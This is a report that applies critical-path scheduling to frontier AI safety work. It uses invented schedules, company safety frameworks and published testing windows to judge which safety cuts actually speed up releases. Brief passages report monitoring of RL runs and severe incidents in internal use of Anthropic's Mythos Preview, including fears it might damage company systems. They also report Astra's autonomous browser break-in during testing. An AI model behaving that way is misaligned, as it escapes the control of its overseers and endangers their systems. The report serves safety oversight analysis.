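# Critical-path and parallel safety work in frontier AI development: which cuts save time

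## The development schedule and its critical path

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their safety work includes testing each model for dangerous abilities, building protections against misuse, monitoring models in use, and researching how to make later models behave as intended. Some of this work has to be finished before the company may start a training run or offer a model to customers. The rest runs alongside development. It takes money, staff and computing power, but no training run or release has to wait for it.

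In *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 post on risk controls from training to release, OpenAI says its new safety requirements "slow the pace of model releases". Whether a particular test or review delays a release depends on what else has to happen first. If a three-week test runs while engineers spend four weeks preparing the product, dropping the test doesn't bring the release forward.

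Planners of industrial construction projects developed the critical-path method in the late 1950s to find which tasks to shorten so that a project finishes sooner. The method uses a list of tasks that shows how long each takes and which others must finish before it can start. For a frontier model, the list starts with the stages of development.

### From pretraining to release

Pretraining comes first. It is usually the largest training stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. For Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, the data included public internet text, public and private datasets, and material that other models had generated, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. (A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model and the results of its tests.)

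Post-training turns the pretrained model into something people can use. It includes reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and the training process adjusts it according to its scores. Developers publish little about how long this takes. One hint comes from March 2026, when OpenAI had reportedly finished pretraining a model codenamed "Spud" and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees to expect a very strong model in "a few weeks". The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* is based on The Information's report about an internal memo. This second-hand account of a forecast supports "weeks" only as a rough order of magnitude.

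During training, the developer saves versions of the model, called checkpoints or snapshots. These affect the schedule because staff can test or use an early one while training continues.

Internal deployment often precedes public release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer for the safety research organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that develops it. The primer predicts that the most advanced systems will be deployed internally first, and that some may never be released. An internal version may have different safeguards and permissions from the public one, and the company can use it for unusually valuable work, such as automating AI research. At OpenAI, employees can give an internally deployed model access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure,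 the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

Before using Mythos Preview internally, Anthropic held a 24-hour review of the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends. Anthropic had not done this for any earlier model, but it worried that this one might damage the company's own systems. The first early version went into internal use on 24 February 2026, and Anthropic announced a limited release six weeks later, on 7 April.

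Internal use is also a form of testing, so a schedule that counts it only as early access to a useful tool leaves out part of the testing. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis from the Institute for Security and Technology, points to Anthropic's admission that the most concerning behaviours emerged only after the review, in monitored internal use. The company had worried most about long tasks on networked systems, which were hard to test in advance.

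Developers run final tests on the version they plan to release. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran its own evaluations and also gave the model to outside groups, including government organisations, to check for risks such as cyberattack and loss of control.

Release can happen in stages. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Two days earlier, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had said that a small group of testers would get the model's advanced cybersecurity capabilities first, and that access for defensive work would widen afterwards. Mythos Preview went only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Anyone who measures a delay has to say which of these dates it moved. Unless stated otherwise, "release" below means the day the first outside users get the model.

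Developers can place a gate, a condition that must be met before the next step begins, at any boundary between stages. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model advances from one to the next. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) reports that most legal obligations apply at external release and that the rules require little disclosure about internal development and use. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed mandatory risk assessments before training and before internal deployment, in addition to testing by government agencies or licensed outside organisations.

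### Which stages overlap

Set out in order, the stages look like a queue. In practice several of them run at once.

Testing of a model can begin on early checkpoints, before its post-training ends. Anthropic's alignment assessment of Mythos Preview discusses some behaviour from earlier snapshots, although most of the published results come from the final one. Internal deployment also overlaps with further development. Employees started using an early version in February, and according to IST, nearly all the severe incidents involved versions earlier than the final model.

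The development of successive models also overlaps. On 28 August 2026, while OpenAI was still preparing Astra for release, it restarted a large RL run that it had been holding back as part of its work on future versions of the model. OpenAI described both efforts in *Path to Astra*, two days before Astra came out. Anthropic likewise wrote in April that it was developing its next generation of general-access models while it studied Mythos Preview.

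A company can also pause one kind of work while continuing another. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in RL training on the latest models meant for deployment. The company's largest planned RL run was still on hold when the post appeared in August, while smaller training runs and evaluations went ahead.

Adding up the lengths of all the safety tasks therefore gives the wrong estimate of how much they delay development. A week of testing a finished model does not by itself delay the training of its successor by a week, and it may not delay the finished model's release either.

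### Critical path and float

James Kelley and Morgan Walker developed their method for the chemical company DuPont, which wanted to use computers to plan engineering projects. In *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (1959), they start from a diagram of jobs in which every job ends before the jobs that depend on it begin, and then go through the diagram twice.

The forward pass calculates how early each job can start. A job that depends on several others can start only when the last of them has finished. Continuing to the end of the diagram gives the earliest completion date for the whole project. The backward pass works back from that date to calculate how late each job can start without delaying the project.

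Float is the difference between the two results: the latest possible start minus the earliest possible start. Kelley and Walker call it total float and write it, for a job that runs from event i to event j, as

total float = tⱼ⁽¹⁾ − tᵢ⁽⁰⁾ − yᵢⱼ

where tⱼ⁽¹⁾ is the latest time at which event j may occur, tᵢ⁽⁰⁾ is the earliest time at which event i can occur, and yᵢⱼ is the length of the job. A job with no float is critical, and any delay to it delays the project by a comparable amount. Critical jobs form at least one unbroken chain from the start of the project to the end. That chain, the longest in the diagram, is the critical path. A delay anywhere else moves the completion date only after it has used up the float.

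Each job must end before its successors begin, so a planner represents the overlaps in AI development by dividing the work into smaller jobs. Testing, for example, becomes two jobs, with early tests following an intermediate checkpoint and final tests following the last one. The early tests can then run alongside the remaining post-training.

DuPont's first live trial, on a $10 million chemical plant, gives an idea of how few jobs may be critical. The team broke construction into 393 jobs and added 156 design and delivery constraints. About 10% of the jobs were critical. Only seven deliveries were critical, and the company's regular schedulers had left three of them off their own list. The computer results indicated that the project could finish two months earlier than planned at no extra cost, and another two months earlier for a 1% rise in variable direct costs, because only the few critical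 jobs needed speeding up. Kelley and Walker contrast this with a manager who has no such analysis and orders every job to be rushed.

These savings were calculated in a trial that DuPont kept separate from the actual management of the project, and Kelley and Walker allow that the first two months may reflect rough estimates or padding in the original plan. The procedure carries over to AI development, but the share of jobs that are critical may not, since a schedule drawn at the level of stages has far fewer tasks than one for a chemical plant.

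### An invented 23-week schedule

The following schedule is invented. Its lengths are round numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy and are not estimates for any real model.

Pretraining takes 12 weeks and post-training takes 6. After post-training, final tests take 3 weeks and launch engineering, which gets the product and its servers ready for customers, takes 4. Safeguards are protections around a model, such as misuse classifiers and access limits. Building them takes 8 weeks and can begin as soon as pretraining ends. Sign-off, the final decision to release, takes 1 week and can start only when all the other tasks are done. The table gives start times in weeks from the start of pretraining.

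| Task | Length (weeks) | Must follow | Earliest start | Latest start | Float (weeks) |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pretraining | 12 | nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Post-training | 6 | pretraining | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Safeguard building | 8 | pretraining | 12 | 14 | 2 |
| Final tests | 3 | post-training | 18 | 19 | 1 |
| Launch engineering | 4 | post-training | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Sign-off | 1 | all other tasks | 22 | 22 | 0 |

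Three paths lead from the start to release. The path through launch engineering takes 12 + 6 + 4 + 1 = 23 weeks. The path through the tests takes 22, and the path through safeguard building takes 21. Release therefore comes at week 23.

Suppose the developer drops the final tests. Launch engineering still ends at week 22 and sign-off still takes a week, so release still comes at week 23. The company has lost three weeks of safety testing and gained no time. Sign-off is the shortest task in the table, but nothing runs beside it, so every day cut from it brings release a day closer. Nothing runs beside pretraining either, so a late start there delays release. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. In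 a schedule like the invented one, a six-week delay to pretraining would delay release by six weeks unless the company shortened a later stage.

Float also determines how far a task can overrun before it delays release. If the final tests reveal a fault and overrun by two weeks, the first week doesn't affect the release date, but the second pushes it to week 24.

If safeguard building takes 14 weeks instead of 8, it ends at week 26 and release moves to week 27. Post-training and launch engineering, which were both critical before, now have 4 weeks of float each, and the tests have 5. In this case safety work does hold up the release, though it would be easy to overstate the delay. Shortening safeguard building from 14 weeks to 10 brings release back to week 23, but further cuts save no time because launch engineering determines the date again. Even skipping the safeguards entirely would therefore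 save only 4 weeks.

In a second variation, safeguard building again takes 8 weeks, but launch engineering takes 1 week instead of 4, as it might for a model added to an existing product. The final tests now determine the release date, which is week 22. Cutting the tests from 3 weeks to 1 moves release up by only one week, to week 21, because the tests would end at week 19 but the safeguards would not be ready until week 20.

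In each case the next-longest path caps the saving. Let L be the length of the longest path in the schedule and M the length of the longest path that avoids the task in question. Then

time saved = the smaller of (weeks cut from the task) and (L − M)

For the tests in the second variation, L is 22 and M is 21, so no cut to the tests can save more than one week. For the tests in the original schedule, L and M are both 23 because the longest path already avoids the tests, so cutting them saves nothing. Kelley and Walker observed a related effect, that more and more of a project's jobs become critical as a planner compresses it.

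The savings from separate cuts therefore cannot simply be added together. In the original schedule, cutting launch engineering from 4 weeks to 1 saves one week and cutting the tests from 3 weeks to 1 saves nothing, but making both cuts saves two weeks.

A step can thus be mandatory and still have float. Whether a test is mandatory depends on company policy or the law, while its float depends on how long the parallel tasks take, including those unrelated to safety. Judging a developer's claim therefore requires the lengths of those tasks as well as the length of the test. For instance, cuts to safety work between the internal deployment of Mythos Preview and its limited release six weeks later could have saved at most six weeks, but estimating the saving would require knowing how long the other paths took.

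Task lengths are less certain in real schedules than in the table. Kelley and Walker also considered jobs with lengths that vary randomly and found no easy way to say how critical such a job is. The tests in the invented schedule have one week of float, so an overrun of more than a week would delay the finish. A planner who is unsure of the lengths should therefore rerun the calculation with pessimistic and optimistic values before concluding that a task won't delay the finish.

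Tasks scheduled in parallel can still compete for the same people or machines. In one of Kelley and Walker's cases, the schedule called for 27 mechanics when only 8 were available, and allowing for the shortage lengthened the critical path by about 20%. At an AI developer, the scarce resource can be computing power. The Decoder reported that OpenAI decided to shut down its video app Sora partly to free capacity for Spud. If safety tests and post-training draw on the same full cluster, the tests can delay a release even though the diagram shows them with float.

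## Sorting safety work into gates, running costs and parallel research

Before anyone can calculate float, they have to decide which safety activities belong in the schedule and what each one holds up. The usual names don't help much. "Alignment work" can mean a step inside an RL run, a review before release, or open-ended research with no date attached, and each affects the calendar differently. Three questions, asked of one activity at a time, sort most cases:

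1. Does a law, policy or order forbid the next step until the activity is done?
2. Does the activity need something that exists only late, such as the final checkpoint?
3. How much float does it have?

A safety activity is a gate if a rule forbids the next development step until the activity is done. The rule may be a law or a published policy, but an order from the chief executive to wait for a result has the same effect on the schedule.

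How early safety work can start depends on when its inputs are ready. Developers cannot run the final tests until post-training produces the final checkpoint, but they can build most of a misuse classifier, a program that detects and blocks dangerous requests, while the model is still in training. If the classifier would delay a release, the developer can start building it sooner without cutting any of it. To save time on the final tests, the developer has to work faster, move some of them to an earlier checkpoint, or do less testing.

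A gate can still have float, as the final tests did in the invented schedule. A test that no rule requires can be critical if managers won't sign off without it.

Running costs have no end point that the next step must wait for. Monitoring, for example, continues for as long as the training run does. It affects the calendar by slowing the stage it is part of, so a planner should use that stage's float.

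### What the policies make a gate

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical capability thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at High significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. A model at Critical creates a new kind of danger, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

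OpenAI's High capability threshold is mainly a release gate. If a model reaches High in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before offering it to outside users. For cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires safeguards against the model itself being misaligned before large-scale internal deployment. For self-improvement, the specific requirements at High cover only security controls.

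At the Critical level, the gate applies earlier, during development. OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Elsewhere, the same document requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. These conditions differ for a planner because meeting a standard requires engineering work that may take much longer than writing the specification.

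OpenAI runs automated tests on each model that the framework covers and sends the results to its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The group can find that the model is below the thresholds, recommend safeguards, or ask for deeper tests, such as red-teaming, in which specialists try to make the model misbehave. It also reviews a report on the safeguards. The chief executive or a delegate then decides whether to release the model.

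OpenAI can shorten this path by reusing safeguards, and it expects that most releases may need few new ones. It also commits to building safeguards as soon as a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. Both practices give the safeguards more float.

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for legal purposes. Under it, a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable "is not deployed unless" OpenAI takes further measures that reduce the risk enough. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI may approve continued development and internal use as well as release. The new document covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, whereas the older Preparedness Framework covers risks of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework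 "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

California law requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and to "implement" and "comply with" it. The developer chooses much of what the framework says, but is then legally bound by those choices. The law's wording is quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

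The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also leaves much of the detail to the companies that sign it. According to METR's quotation of the Code, they define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. They then decide whether the risks are acceptable enough to go ahead with development, release or use. The Code can therefore produce both training gates and release gates, but each company helps set the thresholds.

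Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. METR counts version 3.0 among nine policies with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development. Such conditions vary in strength. In the February 2025 version, a company body had to approve a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) before general release, while a hold on further development was only a possibility.

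METR's count also includes Anthropic, but it predates a rewrite of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the original policy as a promise to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate protections in place in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that unilateral promise.

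Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix contains commitments that depend on what competitors do. The company's research and security goals are public but "not hard commitments". Anthropic does commit to maintaining or improving its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, including classifiers, so a planner should still treat those as a release gate.

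### Eleven activities, sorted

The table sorts eleven activities for a model at High in cybersecurity, mainly using OpenAI's rules. The entries on training reflect requirements that OpenAI described in August 2026. The float column gives rough judgements based on task order, because developers don't publish the task lengths needed to calculate float.

| Activity | Does a rule forbid the next step? | Does it need a late input? | Float | Sort |
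|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | Yes, release | Final runs need the release version; early runs can use a checkpoint | Little for final runs | Release gate |
| Outside red-teaming | Only if the company or an authority requires it | Yes, a near-final model and often its safeguards | Little if sign-off waits for it | Release gate when required |
| Leadership sign-off | Yes, release | Yes, the reports on tests and safeguards | None | Release gate |
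| Misuse classifiers | Yes, release | Only for final checks | Large if an earlier classifier still works | Release gate |
| Review before internal use | Yes, internal use | Yes, a usable checkpoint | None for research that needs the new model | Training gate |
| Securing training environments | Yes, for high-risk runs | No | Large if work starts early; none once a critical run is waiting | Training gate |
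| Monitoring | Yes, for RL runs with tools | No | Same as the stage it runs through | Training gate to install, then a running cost |
| Alignment training within RL | Yes, for the most capable models | It happens during the run | Same as the RL run | Running cost |
| Interpretability | Not usually | Only for work on the final model | Large | Parallel research unless a review needs it |
| Better methods of red-teaming | No | No | Large | Parallel research |
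| Basic alignment research | No | No | Very large | Parallel research |

Monitoring has two entries in the last column because OpenAI has to install it before a run and then operate it throughout. The company requires it for RL training and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that it assessed at High. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A schedule should therefore allow for stoppages as well as the computing power that monitoring uses.

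Alignment training within RL is harder to separate from ordinary training. In August, OpenAI was applying its main alignment techniques across more stages of its most capable models' RL runs. The work included training for honesty and improving the reward models that score behaviour. Extra training attempts lengthen a run, but a better reward model may just replace a worse one, in which case removing it would save little or no time.

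Outside testing can be a gate or run alongside development. OpenAI has third parties test capabilities when it decides that a release warrants it and suitable testers are available. In November 2026 it also arranged for four outside organisations to study its models during training and internal use. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest RL run. These assessments take staff time, but they delay a run or a release only if OpenAI waits for the findings.

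### When research becomes critical

The sorting can change from one model to the next. Parallel research joins the critical path when a model reaches a capability threshold and the developer needs a result its researchers have not yet produced.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could move in this way. Anthropic's current policy has a threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress becomes twice as fast for reasons that plausibly include automation. At that point, Anthropic plans to make meaningful use of interpretability in alignment assessments, log all critical development work, and have AI systems check the logs for problems. A slow month in these projects delays nothing while the threshold is far away. Once a model crosses it, unfinished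 work could delay the next step, although Anthropic has not promised to stop development until every item is ready.

Another item on the same list shows how a developer can prepare for later models. Anthropic wanted an internal method that would find at least as many ways around its classifiers as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for such discoveries. In February 2026 it set a target date of 1 January 2027, with only "moderate confidence" because this was a research problem. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished on 6 October, almost three months early. The target date was not a gate, so missing it would not by itself have delayed a release. Now that the method is ready, a later model that needs it won't have to wait for it.

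Anthropic may already be close to needing some of this work. In November 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Techkoll's article is a short, AI-written Swedish summary of the newspaper's report, and is not enough evidence to say which safety tasks became urgent.

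The invented 23-week schedule shows how much the change can delay release. Suppose a research project starts at the same time as pretraining and takes 30 weeks. While nothing depends on it, release comes at week 23. If the model then crosses a threshold and sign-off has to wait for the project, sign-off starts at week 30 and release moves to week 31, eight weeks later. If the project had started eight weeks before pretraining, it would have ended at week 22 and caused no delay.

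If the company had cancelled the project to save money and started it only at week 21, when the final tests end, release would have come at week 52. The cancellation would have saved no time at first, and it would later have delayed release by 21 weeks compared with letting the project run.

### When a written gate stops binding

A written gate is a condition in a law or policy. It becomes a binding gate only if the developer holds back the next step until it has met the condition. Companies can waive or rewrite their own conditions, so the text alone does not show how a condition will affect the schedule.

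Under OpenAI's framework, company leaders can accept the remaining risk and decide without the Safety Advisory Group, which cannot "filibuster". The board can reverse their decision. OpenAI may also lower its requirements if it confirms that a competitor has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must then acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

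A vague standard also makes it hard to estimate how long a model will take to pass a gate. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the framework's 2025 version, approves of the general direction of the misuse safeguards but finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". Two reviewers could therefore disagree about whether a model has passed.

Anthropic's rewrite in February 2026 changed the condition itself. The company argued that a developer that paused alone might leave the least careful companies to set the pace. It added that this situation had not yet arisen, which suggests that dropping the promise removed a possible future delay rather than an existing one.

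A company can also stop at a gate that it never wrote down. Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run months after it had dropped its promise to pause. Whatever the policy required, that decision set the earliest date the run could start. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the safety of AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. Whether a particular delay is voluntary or required makes no difference to its length, but it matters for predicting the next one, since a company can withdraw a voluntary decision more easily than it can ignore a law.

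OpenAI's treatment of Astra in August 2026 shows that a gate can be narrower in practice than as written. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in the model. Taken literally, "halt further development" would have meant stopping all work on Astra, but OpenAI paused only the internal activities that did not yet meet its stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access.

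By 18 August, some Astra training and evaluation met the new requirements. Engineers still had to move a significant number of other workloads to more secure environments, and OpenAI was prioritizing safety and alignment work.

OpenAI can reasonably argue that this followed its framework. It did not formally place Astra at Critical until 1 September, and the framework requires a halt only until the company has specified an adequate standard. The new controls could count as that standard. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* also describes the slowdown as required by the framework.

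The lack of a formal finding is a poor excuse for continuing, because OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework says the company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached Critical, but on 18 August it still described a revision as future work. The 2025 text lists security practices for High but none for Critical, so outsiders could not use it to check whether the new controls were strong enough. The selective pause fits the written rule only if the August controls were the missing standard for Critical.

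The security requirement on each workload was the binding gate, so the delay to Astra depended on which of the paused workloads were on the critical path. Some work continued, so counting the whole period as a halt in development would overstate the delay. The continued work does not prove that there was no delay, though, because a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of "plans to delay the release".

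## Timing the tests and sign-offs before a release

The invented schedule allows three weeks for final tests and one for sign-off. Developers rarely publish how long their own tests take, so most of the evidence on real schedules concerns outside evaluators, some of whom publish when they had access to a model.

### Complaints about shrinking windows

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testing time at OpenAI had fallen from six months for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, to days for a new model, o3. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, people involved in the tests said they had become less thorough and had too few resources. Sources also said OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

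The newspaper also described a test that takes a lot of preparation, in which testers can fine-tune a model, or train it further on specialised data, to find out how much it could help someone build a biological weapon. OpenAI had committed to specialised misuse tests but had reportedly run them only on older, less capable models. The company cited efficiency gains from automated testing, and Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

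Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported a similar complaint in July 2026 from some unnamed testers, who said they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Testers also often share a single connection to the model and quickly hit a cap on its use, so they can't run large evaluations in the time they have. Raising the cap would take more computing power but allow more testing without lengthening the schedule.

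Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that short windows, limited access and expensive tests all result from developers giving access voluntarily, which means an evaluator has to "stay on their good side".

Both accounts rely heavily on unnamed people, some of whom would benefit from longer windows. Published dates provide a check.

### Documented windows

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the testing windows that developers and evaluators had disclosed up to April 2026. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so the entries need confirming before use.

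Developers' and evaluators' own documents confirm three of the most useful figures. In its system cards, OpenAI gives seven days for METR's work on GPT-4.5 (OpenAI, 2025) and 15 days for METR's work on o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI and SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, give the same dates for the tests of GPT-5.5. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives no test dates, and neither does the summary of outside tests in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, 2026).

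| Model | Release | Evaluator | Testing window | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (history) | March 2023 | Not specified | Six months | The Decoder, citing the Financial Times |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | Outside red-teamers | About 2.5 months before release (inferred) | miclchen, quoting OpenAI |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | METR | 6 days | miclchen, quoting METR |
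| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About 1 week | miclchen, quoting METR |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | METR | 7 days | OpenAI |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or "three weeks" | OpenAI for the first; miclchen, quoting METR, for the second |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | miclchen, quoting METR |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | At most 7 days | miclchen, quoting Anthropic |
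| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | miclchen, quoting METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | miclchen, quoting Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | miclchen, citing Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days (2 to 9 April) | SecureBio and OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June 2026 (limited) | SecureBio | No dates given | SecureBio |
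| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | SecureBio; Irregular, a security firm | No dates given | OpenAI |

The six-month figure for GPT-4 is a poor baseline for a schedule today. It is more than three years old and seems to cover all of the testing, while most of the other rows show how long one outside group had access to a model or worked on it.

In the later rows, some testing windows grew and others shrank. METR's windows at OpenAI grew during 2025, from 7 days for GPT-4.5 in February to three weeks for GPT-5 in August. UK AISI's windows at Anthropic shrank from 8 days for Opus 4.5 to 3 working days for Opus 4.6 about ten weeks later. With so few cases and many windows undisclosed, we can't tell from the table whether testers in general have less time than they used to.

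The reported "days" for o3 also seem to conflict with METR's 15 days. Both figures could be right, since METR was only one of several outside groups and worked on earlier checkpoints. OpenAI's 15 days and METR's three weeks may describe the same period, because three weeks contain 15 working days.

An evaluator may have access to a model for longer than it spends testing it. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025, four weeks before the release, but its evaluation took three weeks, and it shared preliminary results on 1 August.

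### What a short window prevents

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time to develop, and it gave no formal assessment, according to Anthropic's system card as miclchen quotes it. Anthropic still released the model on 5 February, so the release did not depend on a formal assessment from Apollo.

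SecureBio completed an assessment of GPT-5.5 in the eight days it had. It ran four question-and-answer benchmarks, a test of refusals, and two sets of tasks in which the model had to use biological software. Three biologists also spent a total of about 22 hours questioning the model by hand. SecureBio did not systematically test whether a determined user could get round the model's refusals, so it was unsure whether the safeguards would hold. It doesn't attribute this omission to a lack of time, so the omission is only weak evidence that eight days is too short.

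METR had a week with GPT-4.5, which was enough time for what OpenAI calls "quick experiments". OpenAI also gave METR some of its internal test results, and METR's own results seemed consistent with them. Checking a developer's results takes less time than producing a full new set, but the evaluator has to trust more of the developer's work.

Evaluators also need time to correct mistakes. When OpenAI tested whether Astra could break into a web browser without human help, the model succeeded after 29 hours. Experts then found that the browser version in the test lacked some of its normal protections. OpenAI reports that Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. The two runs took 41 hours, more than half of a three-day window, not counting the time experts spent examining the first result.

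### The most that a shorter window can save

The EU's Code of Practice describes "at least 20 business days" as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. According to miclchen, a 2025 evaluation standard called AEF-1 describes the same period as often necessary for substantially novel systems. The shortest window in the table is the 3 working days UK AISI had with Opus 4.6. Going from 20 days to 3 would shorten testing by 17 business days, or just under three and a half weeks.

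A developer would save all 17 days only if no other work held up the release. The next table assumes that launch engineering starts on the same day as the tests and that sign-off waits for both. All figures are in business days.

| Length of launch engineering | Wait before sign-off with 20 days of tests | Wait before sign-off with 3 days of tests | Time saved |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 or less | 20 | 3 | 17 |
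| 5 | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 15 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| 20 or more | 20 or more | 20 or more | 0 |

In the invented 23-week schedule, launch engineering takes four weeks (20 business days), so the final tests could grow from three weeks to four without delaying the release.

Shortening the testing window saves less time for a developer that already allows much less than 20 days. SecureBio's window for GPT-5.5 included six weekdays, so cutting it to three could have saved at most three. GPT-5 is closer to the Code's figure, since METR's access began 20 weekdays before the release, although it is unclear whether that access lasted until the release.

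Published dates can also suggest whether a test had float. SecureBio's access to GPT-5.5 ended on 9 April, and OpenAI published the system card two weeks later, on 23 April. If nothing in those two weeks depended on SecureBio's findings, its tests could have run for up to two weeks longer without delaying the release. If OpenAI spent the time acting on the findings, the tests may have been critical. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the company also collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before the release. Those trials needed a working model too, and they could have taken as long as the safety tests.

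### Testing earlier instead of testing less

Moving a test earlier can save as much time as dropping it. In the variation of the invented schedule with one week of launch engineering, cutting two weeks of final tests saved one week. Running those two weeks of tests on a checkpoint during post-training would also save one week without reducing testing time, but two-thirds of the testing would then be on an earlier version of the model.

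OpenAI already spreads its tests across a model's development. For GPT-4.5, it ran automated tests for dangerous capabilities throughout training and on early post-trained checkpoints, then ran a set of automated tests again on the version it launched. It has given outside evaluators early checkpoints since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

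The main drawback of testing checkpoints is that the tested model may differ from the released one. SecureBio tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 that differed slightly from the deployed model, and it planned to repeat its tests on the deployed version. For the same launch, OpenAI gave UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a checkpoint it described as representative of the launch version. A former technical employee quoted in the Financial Times report called testing on checkpoints bad practice. OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, but outsiders have few ways to verify this.

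Tests of a model's knowledge are better candidates for an early checkpoint than tests of its refusals, which should wait for the final version. SecureBio gave two variants of GPT-5.6 Sol a task that involved getting dangerous genetic sequences past DNA suppliers' screening systems. The launch candidate refused outright, while the variant without trained refusals found a known but inconvenient way past one commercial system on most attempts. The results differed mainly because of refusal training, which a developer can still change late in post-training.

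Even a knowledge test needs some repetition, because further training can add abilities. A dangerous result on an early checkpoint gives the developer more time to build safeguards, but a reassuring one might not hold for the final model.

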